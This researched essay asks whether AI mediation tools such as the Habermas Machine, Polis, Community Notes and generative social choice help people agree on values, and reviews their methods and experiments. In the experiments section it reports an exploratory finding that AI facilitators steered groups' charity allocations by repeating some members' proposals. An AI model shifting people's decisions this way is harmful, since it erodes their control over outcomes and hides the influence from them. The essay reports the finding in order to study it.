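# Whether AI coordination tools will make later agreement on values easier

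## What would it mean for AI tools to make agreement on values easier?

AI coordination tools are systems that help people find common ground, negotiate, or check that others are keeping a deal. A few exist as prototypes or commercial services, but most are still designs. They come up in debates about the long-run future because several writers recommend deferral, which means postponing decisions about which values should guide powerful AI or humanity over the very long term. One argument for deferral is that AI will later help people who disagree about values reach agreement.

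### Why postpone the question

Human values are hard to write down, and people dispute them. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks how to design a system that aligns with morality when neither its designers nor the people it affects can agree about what is moral. Even people who agreed on a general theory, such as consequentialism (the view that the rightness of a choice depends on its results), would probably still disagree about which version of it to build in.

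Past attempts to describe an ideal society have also aged badly. In *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill observes that in every generation since Plato, some people have been confident that they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. He recommends aiming for an intermediate society that is safe, keeps many futures open, and is good at working out where to go next. He and Toby Ord had earlier promoted a more specific version, the "long reflection", a stable period in which people would debate what a flourishing society is before committing themselves to one. The Global Priorities Institute imagined this lasting perhaps tens of thousands of years, in a passage quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*.

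*Which questions can't we punt?*, also from Forethought, recommends that researchers on AI strategy leave many questions to later people, who will have AI to do much of the thinking. The paper's guess is that research capacity in the field will reach a hundred times today's level in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

None of this guarantees agreement, because later people could know far more than anyone does now and still want incompatible futures. Waiting would then have improved the arguments without ending the dispute. The prediction that AI tools will make agreement easier is supposed to address this possibility.

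There are other objections to deferral. The economist Robin Hanson argues, in excerpts reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, that small everyday choices add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries, he argues, would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war. If he is right, people would have to agree to wait, and they would need help reaching that agreement early. *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that lack of time to think may not be the main problem with human judgement, so more time, or an AI that sincerely helps people think, might not be enough.

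### The claim as a comparison

Suppose the parties to a dispute about values try to settle it today through argument, votes, human mediators, courts or treaties, and they or their successors try again later with AI tools as well. The claim under test is that the later attempt is more likely to produce an arrangement the parties accept, or produces one with less time, effort or money, in good part because of the tools. Their acceptance counts only if they would still accept the arrangement after learning how the tools had influenced them.

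The comparison is hard to make because the dispute itself will change in the meantime. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that the result of any bargain depends on each party's power and on what would happen without an agreement. Both can change. A party that needs a deal today may be strong enough in twenty years to do without one, and no mediator, however skilled, would make up for that. The stakes can also rise, since people who now agree on curing diseases and ending poverty may find less to agree on once they have done both.

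An experiment in which a tool helps a group today is evidence about the tool, but it doesn't show whether a later dispute will resemble the one in the experiment.

### Facts, interests and values

People who argue about legalising euthanasia are usually having several arguments at once.

Some of the argument is about facts, such as whether legalisation would lead relatives or hospitals to put pressure on old and disabled people, and whether doctors can reliably tell a settled wish to die from a treatable depression. Forethought's essay on convergence also uses this example, in which two people may differ over legalisation only because they expect it to affect society differently.

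Other parts are about interests. Some people stand to gain or lose from the law whatever they think of it morally, including a doctor who does not want to take part, a hospital that would have to offer the service, a family worn out by years of care and a patient who wants the option.

Suppose everyone accepts the same forecasts and nobody has a personal stake. One person may still believe that deliberately ending an innocent life is wrong, even at the patient's request, while another believes that a competent adult is entitled to decide. This is a value disagreement, a dispute about what is good or right that would remain even if the parties agreed on all the facts.

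Robinson makes similar distinctions with everyday examples. Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, and evidence can settle that. Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, and they need a fair compromise because there is no truth for them to find. Emma thinks she and Fred ought to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such duty, although both would enjoy the holiday equally. Robinson finds it unclear what sort of solution to look for in this last case. One could apply a moral theory and largely ignore the details of the disagreement, look for a compromise, or treat the spread of opinion as evidence about which view is true. She argues that the choice should depend on moral risk. Her account assumes that Emma and Fred are disputing a fact of some kind, but a value disagreement doesn't require that assumption. People can disagree over euthanasia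 whether or not there is a moral fact that one of them has missed.

AI systems seem well suited to correcting factual errors and pointing out slips in reasoning, and a good negotiator can often satisfy an interest with money or an exemption. If an AI mediator helped opponents agree on a euthanasia bill, they might have agreed on a forecast of its effects, or exempted reluctant doctors, without changing their values. That would be useful, and possibly common if much moral disagreement stems from disagreement about facts, but it would not show that the tool can help resolve disagreements about values.

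### What counts as agreement

Writers use "agreement" for at least three outcomes, and the tools may be good at producing one and poor at producing another.

Convergence means that people come to hold the same values. In the euthanasia case, the person who thought the practice wrong would come to think it permissible, or the other way round. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a stricter standard. They ask whether most people with power would arrive at the *correct* moral view and be moved to act on it. People who all settled on the same mistaken view would converge in the ordinary sense but fail that standard.

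Compromise doesn't change the parties' values. For example, two sides in a dispute over euthanasia might accept a law that permits it for the terminally ill, lets doctors refuse, and pays for better palliative care, while each still thinks the other is wrong. Some compromises do better than splitting the difference. In a moral trade, each party thinks the exchange makes the world better by its own values. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter, each changing a habit to please the other.

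People can also agree on a procedure and accept the result. For example, both sides might promise in advance to respect a referendum on euthanasia. The losers would keep their values and get none of the terms they wanted, but they would treat the result as legitimate. Robinson quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who similarly asks for a fair way to decide on AI's principles without moral agreement.

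People can disagree about procedures too. Gabriel discusses John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Robinson replies that people can dispute both what anyone would choose under those conditions and how much a hypothetical choice should bind them. The choice of procedure also matters because under majority rule, for example, a majority could ban something that it has little use for but a minority values highly.

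How much deferral can achieve depends on which of these outcomes its supporters want. A compromise or an accepted procedure may be enough for those who want to avoid a fight over the future. But a compromise between the old positions falls short for those who want to discover the right values and live by them, even if an AI makes it easy to reach.

### The tools

The fullest list comes from Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which belongs to the series that Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set out in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). It has six families, in rough order of how achievable they are with present technology:

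- In mediation, an AI system interviews the members of a group privately, maps where they agree and differ, and keeps revising a proposal until it has the broadest backing it can find.
- In automated negotiation, AI delegates, each acting for one party, bargain through a neutral system and bring a proposed deal back to the people they represent.
- In arbitration, a neutral AI adjudicator takes evidence from both sides of a dispute and rules on it quickly and cheaply, with human appeal as a fallback.
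- In matchmaking, AI assistants search in the background for people who would gain from meeting, trading or forming a coalition, and introduce them.
- In oversight, AI systems compare an institution's internal records with its public claims and flag the mismatches without publishing the records.
- In confidential verification, an AI auditor inspects one party's private data, reports to both parties on the questions they agreed to ask, and then deletes the data.

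Several of these depend on AI delegates that can represent a person faithfully, which Forethought treats as a technology in its own right.

Most of the tools on the list would help people find partners for deals, settle terms and make sure that everyone keeps their word. In economists' language, they would lower transaction costs. Mediation tools come closest to dealing with the content of people's views, but even they are designed to find proposals the members can live with, not to change what the members value. If the tools work as Forethought describes, they should help people compromise and run procedures well before they help people's values converge.

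### The main answers

Five answers to this question are in circulation, and Forethought's researchers have contributed to most of them. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, draws extensively on Forethought's earlier work, so agreement between the two should count for less than agreement between independent sources.

Optimists think the tools will help. Forethought thinks people miss many mutually beneficial deals, and expects that speeding up some versions of these tools would do good on balance, but its examples are mostly about trade, war and government. 80,000 Hours comes closer to discussing values. One of its more speculative ideas is that AI tools for moral progress could help people reason through ethical questions and perhaps agree more as a society.

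Moorhouse and MacAskill make the more limited claim that the tools will help people compromise but do little to make their values converge. They expect people with superintelligent advisers to keep disagreeing, because they will start from different views and reflect in different ways. They are more hopeful about bargains between people with different moral views, which AI could make very easy to find and enforce, though they worry that threats could spoil the gains.

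A third possibility is that the tools will harden factions. The same essay by Forethought makes a passing analogy to politicians, who choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken. The essay doesn't go this far, but if people pick their AI advisers the same way, each group could become better at arguing for and acting on what it already believed.

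Another view is that the tools will serve whoever runs them or gets them first. Forethought warns that the tools it proposes could help companies collude or a small group plot a coup, and might by default favour wealthy actors. 80,000 Hours likewise expects the most powerful actors to have better technology unless someone makes a deliberate effort to spread it.

Finally, the tools may come too late. 80,000 Hours warns that if people wait for the market to supply them, the tools may arrive only after AGI (AI that matches humans across most tasks). *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, from Elicit, a company that builds AI research software, suggests that superintelligence may arrive only six to twelve months after AI begins to speed up AI research. Stefan Torges of Forethought attributes the delay to people, because AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". In the discussion under *Which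 questions can't we punt?*, one commenter finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that large amounts of AI analysis will be applied to a key issue before it reaches a crisis point, partly because AI's engineering skill could run ahead of its philosophical skill. The reply is that such tools are an obvious thing to build, and that people will probably have started on them before the most radical changes happen.

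## How do AI tools look for common ground?

Several mediation tools already exist. They all start from a collection of opinions or votes, but they look for different things in it, which affects whose views end up in the result.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained it to write group statements, which are meant to express what a group's members can jointly endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators.

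The groups had up to five members, who never spoke to each other and spent about fifteen minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, and Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe the procedure:

1. Each member writes a short paragraph giving a position and the reasons for it.
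2. A large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) reads all the paragraphs and writes a batch of candidate group statements, 16 by Chooi and colleagues' account.
3. A second model predicts, from each member's paragraph, how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting method called the Schulze rule and keeps the winner. It repeats the process until it has four winners.
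5. The members rank these four statements themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one.
6. Each member writes a critique of that statement. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to a simulated election, in which software votes on people's behalf before they see anything. The developers' tests showed that this election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that people endorsed highly. The election depends on good predictions, and the developers found that a small, dated model trained on participants' own rankings predicted better than a much larger general-purpose one. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that such a model may misread people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in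 non-standard English.

An earlier version of the machine added up predicted approval scores instead of counting rankings. Its designers could weight everyone equally or, at the other extreme, count only the most dissatisfied member. Adding scores treats one person's "strongly agree" as worth the same as another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems, but they discard information about how much people care.

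### The Schulze rule with five people

Suppose five people use the machine to discuss euthanasia, and it offers three statements:

- P would permit euthanasia for any competent adult who asks.
- L would permit it only for the terminally ill, let doctors refuse, and pay for better palliative care.
- N would keep the ban and pay for better palliative care.

Three of the five rank them P, L, N. The other two rank them N, L, P. The Schulze rule starts by comparing the statements in pairs:

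| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| P against L | 3 | 2 |
| P against N | 3 | 2 |
| L against N | 3 | 2 |

Under the Schulze rule, a statement that beats every other one wins. P beats both of the others, so it becomes the group statement, even though two of the five people like it least and nobody ranks L last.

The rule needs more steps when majority preferences form a cycle. If three people rank three statements in the order A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B, then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The rule then compares chains of victories, counting each chain as only as strong as its weakest victory. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, and so wins, because its direct win over B has a strength of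 5, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 4.

Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze rule is majoritarian, since it will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority, as it did with P. The machine's developers had checked how much minorities influenced the results. They converted the opinions and the winning statements into numerical representations of their meaning and estimated how much each opinion contributed to the winning statement. Minority opinions counted roughly in proportion to the minority's size in the first round, and more than proportionally after the critiques. Chooi and colleagues reply that this holds only on average, so it doesn't guarantee protection for the minority in a particular group. The two opponents of euthanasia could use their critiques to push the machine towards something like L, but if P were still on offer, the other three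 could vote for it.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) suspect that a machine rewarded when people endorse its statements would give a very large group short, bland ones. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, then finding common ground at each table, among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, but the proposal still needs testing.

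### Polis

Polis, an online tool that several governments have used, handles large groups by requiring much less of each person. Participants submit short statements, which others can vote on (agree, disagree or pass) but not reply to.

The votes form a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty, because few people vote on everything. With 200 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 200 dimensions. To plot everyone on a flat map, the software finds the two directions along which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike appear close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into opinion groups. It uses only the votes, so a group can include people of different parties, ages and religions.

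Polis also looks for statements with high agreement in every group, which its developers call group-informed consensus. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. Suppose 80% of participants belong to one group and 20% to another. A statement with 95% support in the large group and 20% in the small one has 80% support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement with 70% support in the large group and 65% in the small one has 69% support overall but scores 0.46, so Polis ranks it higher.

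The multiplication gives each opinion group something close to a veto, whatever its size. But this protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. It may miss a minority that votes like other participants on most statements but differs on one that matters greatly to it.

Polis ranks statements that people wrote. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) treats this as important and proposes that AI look for agreement among positions people have already expressed, because an AI that writes the consensus itself risks taking the place of deliberation. The Habermas Machine does write the consensus. Its developers argue that votes on separate statements leave out much of people's reasoning, and that a language model can use that reasoning to find a formulation no participant had thought of.

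### Community Notes

The social network X uses Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, to attach corrections and context to posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's as helpful or unhelpful. X selects which notes to show by bridging, which means ranking content by whether people who usually disagree with each other all approve of it. Community Notes places people along a continuous scale, whereas Polis sorts them into groups.

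Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula. For each rater and note, the model predicts a rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The constant captures how generous raters are in general, and the rater term captures how generous this particular rater is. The two viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they don't. The note term is the helpfulness that the other terms don't account for, and it is the note's score. X labels a note helpful if the score is at least 0.40. The model estimates all these numbers from the ratings, with no information about who is on the left or the right. It does this by minimising its prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty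 on the note term is five times the penalty on the viewpoints (0.15 against 0.03), so the model uses viewpoint to explain as much as it can before using the note term.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the constant is 0.5, every rater has average generosity, and half of the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the other half −1.

If raters on both sides find a note helpful, viewpoint can't explain their ratings, because any note viewpoint that raises the predicted rating for one side lowers it for the other. The note term has to supply the missing 0.5, or slightly less after the penalty, so the note passes. If one side rates the note helpful and the other unhelpful, a note viewpoint of +0.5 or −0.5 predicts every rating perfectly, so the score is zero.

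The penalties matter most when only one side has rated the note and everyone on that side liked it. Either the note term or the viewpoint could account for the 100% approval. Because the penalty on the note term is five times as heavy, the solution with the lowest total penalty gives the viewpoint five times as large a share. The note's score is then about 0.08, far below the threshold, so a note can't pass with approval from only one side, however many people on that side rate it.

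Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging with the system's earlier rule, which required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". In a survey of Twitter users, Democrats found the notes chosen by bridging about three percentage points more helpful than those from the baseline methods, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful.

The model represents disagreement narrowly, though, on a single viewpoint scale, partly because adding a second barely improved its predictions in 2022. The core model still had one scale in 2026, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), although X had added models for particular topics and groups, and a filter that blocks notes with a strongly one-sided viewpoint. The core model gives no special weight to people whose disagreement with everyone else doesn't follow the main scale. The 2022 version also dropped raters whose judgements too often differed from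 the model's provisional labels, along with some people who had written poorly rated notes. These filters removed about half of the raters, so approval across viewpoints was measured only among those who remained.

People who rate notes also answer an easier question than people trying to settle a disagreement about values. They judge whether a note adds useful context to a post that may be misleading, and two people can agree on that even if they completely disagree about the views the post expresses.

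### Generative social choice

All three systems reward statements that appeal widely. On an issue like abortion, there may be no useful statement that does, and a group may learn more from a short list that covers the main positions fairly.

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually assumes a fixed list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) extends it to cases where a language model can write new options. The paper presents a method for doing this and proves what the method will deliver if the model works as assumed.

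Balanced justified representation is a guarantee about how well a list of statements represents a group of people. Suppose five statements are to represent 100 people, and the method assigns 20 people to each statement. The guarantee rules out any group of 20 or more people who all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statements below that level. A fifth of the people are therefore entitled to a fifth of the list if they agree closely enough. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including those nobody has written.

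The method builds the list one statement at a time. It prompts the language model for the statement that would most please a group of 20 of the 100 people, as measured by the group's least satisfied member. It adds the statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people who like it best, and repeats with the other 80.

The proof assumes that the model can perfectly predict how much anyone would like any statement, and can always find the best one. Fish and colleagues tested how close OpenAI's GPT-4o came to this. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it put pairs of ratings in the right order 87% of the time. It was poor at working out which people could agree with each other, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for this and had the model write statements for the resulting clusters. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer,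 Fish and Procaccia, 2025) later proved a version of the guarantee that allows for errors and weakens gradually as they grow.

A language model can also read only a limited amount at once. If it can consider no more than an eighth of the participants at a time, the number of requests needed to guarantee fair representation can grow exponentially with the number of people. Fish and colleagues prove this using contrived cases in which every small set of people has a statement that only they like. If real opinions have more structure, a random sample is enough, and its size needn't grow with the population.

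In August 2024 the researchers tried the method on abortion policy with 100 US residents. Three of the five resulting statements were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. They then showed the statements to 100 new people and assigned 20 people to each, choosing the assignment with the highest average rating. Of these people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

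For comparison, the researchers also gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and simply asked it for five statements, and 78 people gave that list one of the top two ratings. As a stricter check, the researchers looked for the largest group that shared a complaint of the kind the guarantee rules out. That group had five members for their own list and nine for the simple one, and it would have needed 20 to violate the guarantee. Their method did better on both measures, but in this trial most of the benefit came from having a capable model and a list of five statements.

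### Guarantees for minorities

A list of statements can represent a minority by including a statement of its own, without giving it any influence over a joint decision. Chooi and colleagues look for a guarantee that holds when the group must choose one statement from an unlimited number of possible statements.

AI tools adapt the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin in the 1980s. A group can veto a share of the possible statements that matches its share of the participants. If 30% of the participants all prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to a given statement, they can block it. The core consists of the statements that no group can block.

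In the euthanasia example, the two opponents are 40% of the group, so they can block P if they both prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. They prefer L and N, two of the three statements (67%), so P is blocked. The three supporters are 60% of the group, so they need to prefer more than 40% of the statements to N. They prefer P and L (67%), so N is blocked too. Neither side can block L, because each prefers only one statement (33%) to it. The Schulze rule chose P from the same rankings.

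When the number of statements is unlimited, a coalition's share has to be defined by something measurable. Chooi and colleagues use the probability that a given source, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, would produce each statement. Their method draws many statements from the source. It then picks a person at random, deletes the remaining statement that person likes least, and repeats this with other random people until one statement is left. With high probability, that statement is in the core or close to it.

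The number of statements needed depends on how close to the core the result should be, not on how many people take part, but it can still be large. By their formula, guaranteeing a result within 0.1 of the core with 95% probability takes almost 10,800 statements. Nobody would read that many to find the worst one, so software would have to predict people's preferences at this scale, as it does in the Habermas Machine.

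Far smaller samples were enough in the researchers' experiments, which used simulated people. A language model played 100 characters with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each, and ranked all the statements from each character's point of view. The voting methods saw only 20 characters and 20 statements. Each result's score was roughly the fraction of voters one would have to ignore before no coalition could block the winner, so lower is better. On abortion, a method based on vetoes scored 0.0008, the Schulze rule 0.011, and a simple count of first choices 0.087. The Schulze rule still did fairly well, and a minority would have little to fear from it in the average case, but the guarantee matters in exceptional cases.

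The same experiments suggest that just asking a chatbot for common ground is risky. When all the characters were conservatives, a model given 20 of their statements wrote compromises on abortion that scored 0.23, worse than the 0.18 for a statement picked at random (lower is better). Chooi and colleagues had predicted that models tuned to the general population would do poorly with groups that lean one way.

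Their guarantee assumes that the source of the statements is fair. In the example, adding three more versions of P that differ only in detail changes the outcome, even though nobody changes their mind. The supporters like all three better than L, and the opponents like all three less than P. The opponents now prefer only two of the six statements (33%) to P, so they can no longer block it. The supporters prefer four of the six (67%) to L, which is enough to block L, the compromise.

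The Schulze rule resists this trick, because adding near-copies of a statement doesn't change which position wins if everyone treats the copies as interchangeable. The Habermas Machine's developers chose it for that reason. Chooi and colleagues respond with an example in which a model produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule selects it. Under their veto rule, even a small minority can block the insult because it is such a small share of the statements. Both rules can fail, and whoever controls the source of the statements has more power under the veto rule.

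### Tools that report disagreement

Some designers think it is a mistake to seek a single agreed text when the dispute is about values. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for policymakers that treats a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. The system lists people with a stake in a policy and gives each a background and a set of values. Language models then play these characters in a structured debate. Each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an objection that nobody answers counts as conceded. The system resolves the disagreements it can and describes the rest, and its reports assess each position by that position's own values.

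This could help a policymaker see that two camps expect the same outcome but disagree on a principle. But the stakeholders are simulated, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating the output as a consultation with the public. They give no results on whether the system describes real disagreements accurately.

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype designed to help individual users understand how their moral commitments fit together and where those commitments differ from a coherent opposing view, without assuming that the two sides can or should converge. Its effects have not yet been tested in controlled experiments.

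A clear account of a disagreement might help the parties bargain by showing them which points are negotiable, though it doesn't settle the disagreement. It would also make it harder to mistake vague wording for agreement.

### What each tool optimises

Given the same five people and the same three statements on euthanasia, the tools would produce different results:

| Tool | What it optimises | Result |
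|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Endorsement, counted by majorities | P |
| Polis | A map of opinion, and approval in every group | Two groups, and L if both would vote for it |
| Community Notes model | Approval across viewpoints | L, if both sides rate it well |
| Generative social choice, with a list of two | Proportional representation | P and N |
| Proportional veto core | A statement that no coalition can block | L, with only these three in the pool |
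| KITA AI | A map of the disagreement | Simulated arguments for each position |

What the opponents of euthanasia get, whether a compromise, a statement of their own or nothing, depends on which tool the group uses.

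## Do AI mediators bring people closer together in experiments?

In the largest set of experiments, people who used the Habermas Machine ended up with slightly closer positions. Later researchers put AI into live conversations or used it to prepare people for them. They found that it could improve a discussion or help a group solve a problem, but found little evidence that it brings opinions closer together than conversation alone does. None of them separated disagreements about values from other disagreements, and none checked whether groups still held their new views a week later.

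### Agreement through written statements

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments on the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the UK, 2,473 of whom supplied training data. To compare the machine with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members compared a statement from the mediator with one from the machine and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

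The machine's statements were longer than the human mediators' (126 words on average, against 105), and length affected people's ratings. People still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't show how the machine would do against a professional. A separate panel of 155 judges thought the machine's statements were clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

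People can prefer a statement without moving closer to each other, so the researchers also asked participants for their positions before and after each session. They measured group agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group of five scores 20 points if it splits 3–2 and 60 if it splits 4–1. Across three sets of groups totaling 1,692 people, agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a 3–2 group adds 40 points, so the average gain equals about one such switch in every five groups. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

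Participants reported no change in their opinion in 60.3% of cases and a move towards the group's opinion in 30.1%. Yet in 66.6% of cases they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own paragraph did. So in at least a quarter of cases, people reported no change and still preferred the group's wording. The machine had probably worded something they already believed better than they had. Tessler and colleagues add that people may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because they consider the process fair. That would be closer to accepting a procedure than to convergence.

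As a control, the researchers had another 372 people read and rate each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement in these groups didn't change. But the mediator may not have to be an AI. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged by a similar amount on questions where they had preferred the human mediator's statement. Consulting people privately and offering them a shared text may be what helps, in which case the AI's main advantage is that it writes the text in seconds, while a person takes several minutes.

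The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. The participants discussed nine questions in small groups over three weekly one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Agreement within the groups rose again. Across the assembly as a whole, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five questions:

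| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts was weaker, and views on Brexit didn't move. At a talk summarised in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), an audience member asked about polarised topics like Brexit. Tessler replied that the method had produced small but significant shifts in opinion and had left deeply entrenched issues largely unaffected.

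A shift in one direction doesn't necessarily leave a population less divided, either. By the end, about half of the assembly supported easier entry for asylum seekers, a more even split than at the start.

### When people can already talk

The people who read each other's opinions without a mediator couldn't reply. Outside an experiment, people who want to agree can usually have a conversation, so a live AI facilitator has to improve on ordinary conversation.

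Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 879 people in groups of three. In each of three rounds, every member divided a budget among three charities, discussed the choice with the group by text for five minutes, and then divided the budget again. In the first study, 204 people tried facilitators built on three AI models. In the second, 675 people had one round with an AI that summarised the discussion, one with an AI that stepped in when it detected problems such as hasty agreement, and one with no AI.

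The researchers scored how similar a group's allocations were on a scale where 100 means identical and 25 is the level expected by chance. Scores did not rise significantly more with the AI facilitators than with no AI. The estimated effects were positive, so a small benefit is possible.

The experiment left little room for AI to increase agreement, though. The researchers told participants that groups with more agreement would have more influence over how $7,200 in real donations was divided, and checked that they understood this. Every group therefore had a reason to agree, with or without AI. After the first discussion, half of the groups already scored 91 or more. Some members may also have copied the others' numbers to gain influence, without changing their minds about which charity deserved the money. In that case, even a large rise in the score would have shown that people had compromised,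 but not that their views had converged. Parisi and colleagues think facilitators could help more where people have real conflicts of interest or hold different information.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used AI before the conversation instead of during it, and didn't pay people to agree. They assigned 1,173 people in the United States to 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) to work, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, people spent seven minutes on one of three activities:

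- Some chatted with an AI that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent would reason.
- Some answered similar questions in writing, on their own.
- Some watched an unrelated video.

Talking brought people closer even without any preparation. In the video groups, the gap between the two most extreme members shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale during the discussion, compared with 0.45 in the writing groups and 0.56 in the AI groups. Li and colleagues suggest that reflecting with AI may prepare people to reach deeper consensus, but they report only that each reduction differs from zero, not that the AI groups' reduction differs from the others. They also measured the gap from the end of the seven minutes, so the figures exclude any change during the reflection.

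Over the whole session, people changed their opinions by almost the same amount in all three conditions: 0.73 points with AI, 0.76 with writing and 0.79 with the video. The AI seems to have made some of the change happen earlier. Before the discussion began, 30% of the people who had talked to the AI had changed their rating, compared with 17% of those who had watched the video. The video watchers then changed more during the discussion.

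Part of the Habermas Machine's success may therefore come from its comparison group. A mediator supplies the only real exchange between people who can't reply to each other, but AI has less to add when they can talk, because conversation achieves much of what a mediator does. Tessler and colleagues didn't compare the machine with five people talking to each other for fifteen minutes, which is how long it takes to mediate one question.

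### Which way groups move

People can move closer because both sides shift their views or because the minority gives in. With the Habermas Machine, the AI-written statements and the participants' views moved in opposite directions.

The critiques raised the weight of minority opinions in the statements from 0.29, which matched the minorities' average share of the members, to 0.36. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They also ranked it above statements from a version of the machine that had not seen their critiques, so they didn't prefer it only because they had put more work into it.

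Among groups that disagreed at the start, however, the majority gained supporters in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%. A minority could therefore gain influence over the text while losing members. Some people may have switched because they heard a good argument and others because they wanted to fit in, and ratings of their positions don't distinguish the two. Tessler and colleagues tested whether people moved towards whichever side the machine's statements favoured, and found no significant relationship in either the main experiments or the assembly.

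Parisi and colleagues found signs of steering, which means a tool shifting what a group decides, whether or not anyone intended it. Compared with rounds without AI, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when the facilitator looked for problems in the discussion, and 3.8 points less when it summarised. In the first study, a facilitator built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share given to an animal welfare charity.

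The transcripts suggest that the facilitators shifted allocations by repeating some members' proposals in their summaries. If one member proposes giving a charity only 5% and the others haven't settled on a figure, repeating the proposal makes it look more official, and the others start from there. The shifts were larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more. Repetition alone doesn't explain why both facilitators lowered the same charity's share, unless they happened to repeat low proposals more often than high ones. The researchers treat the finding as exploratory because they hadn't chosen their sample size to detect it.

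If the finding holds up, measuring agreement isn't enough to show that a mediator is neutral. Two mediators could lead the same group to equal agreement on different decisions, so whoever chose the mediator would have influenced the decision.

### Better discussions and better decisions

AI can improve a discussion without bringing the participants' opinions closer. Li and colleagues' main measure was the Discourse Quality Index, which scores messages on criteria such as how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments and try to build consensus. Groups that had reflected with AI scored higher than both the video groups (d = 0.31) and the writing groups (d = 0.27), where Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A d of 0.31 means that about 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group.

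The benefit appeared only in groups that disagreed at the start (d = 0.38 compared with the video). In the 88 groups that began without opposing views, quality was similar in all three conditions.

The AI model that guided the reflection also scored the discussions. Li and colleagues compared its scores with another model's and with human judgements of 108 messages, and found them consistent. The model might still give higher scores to a style of reasoning it had just encouraged.

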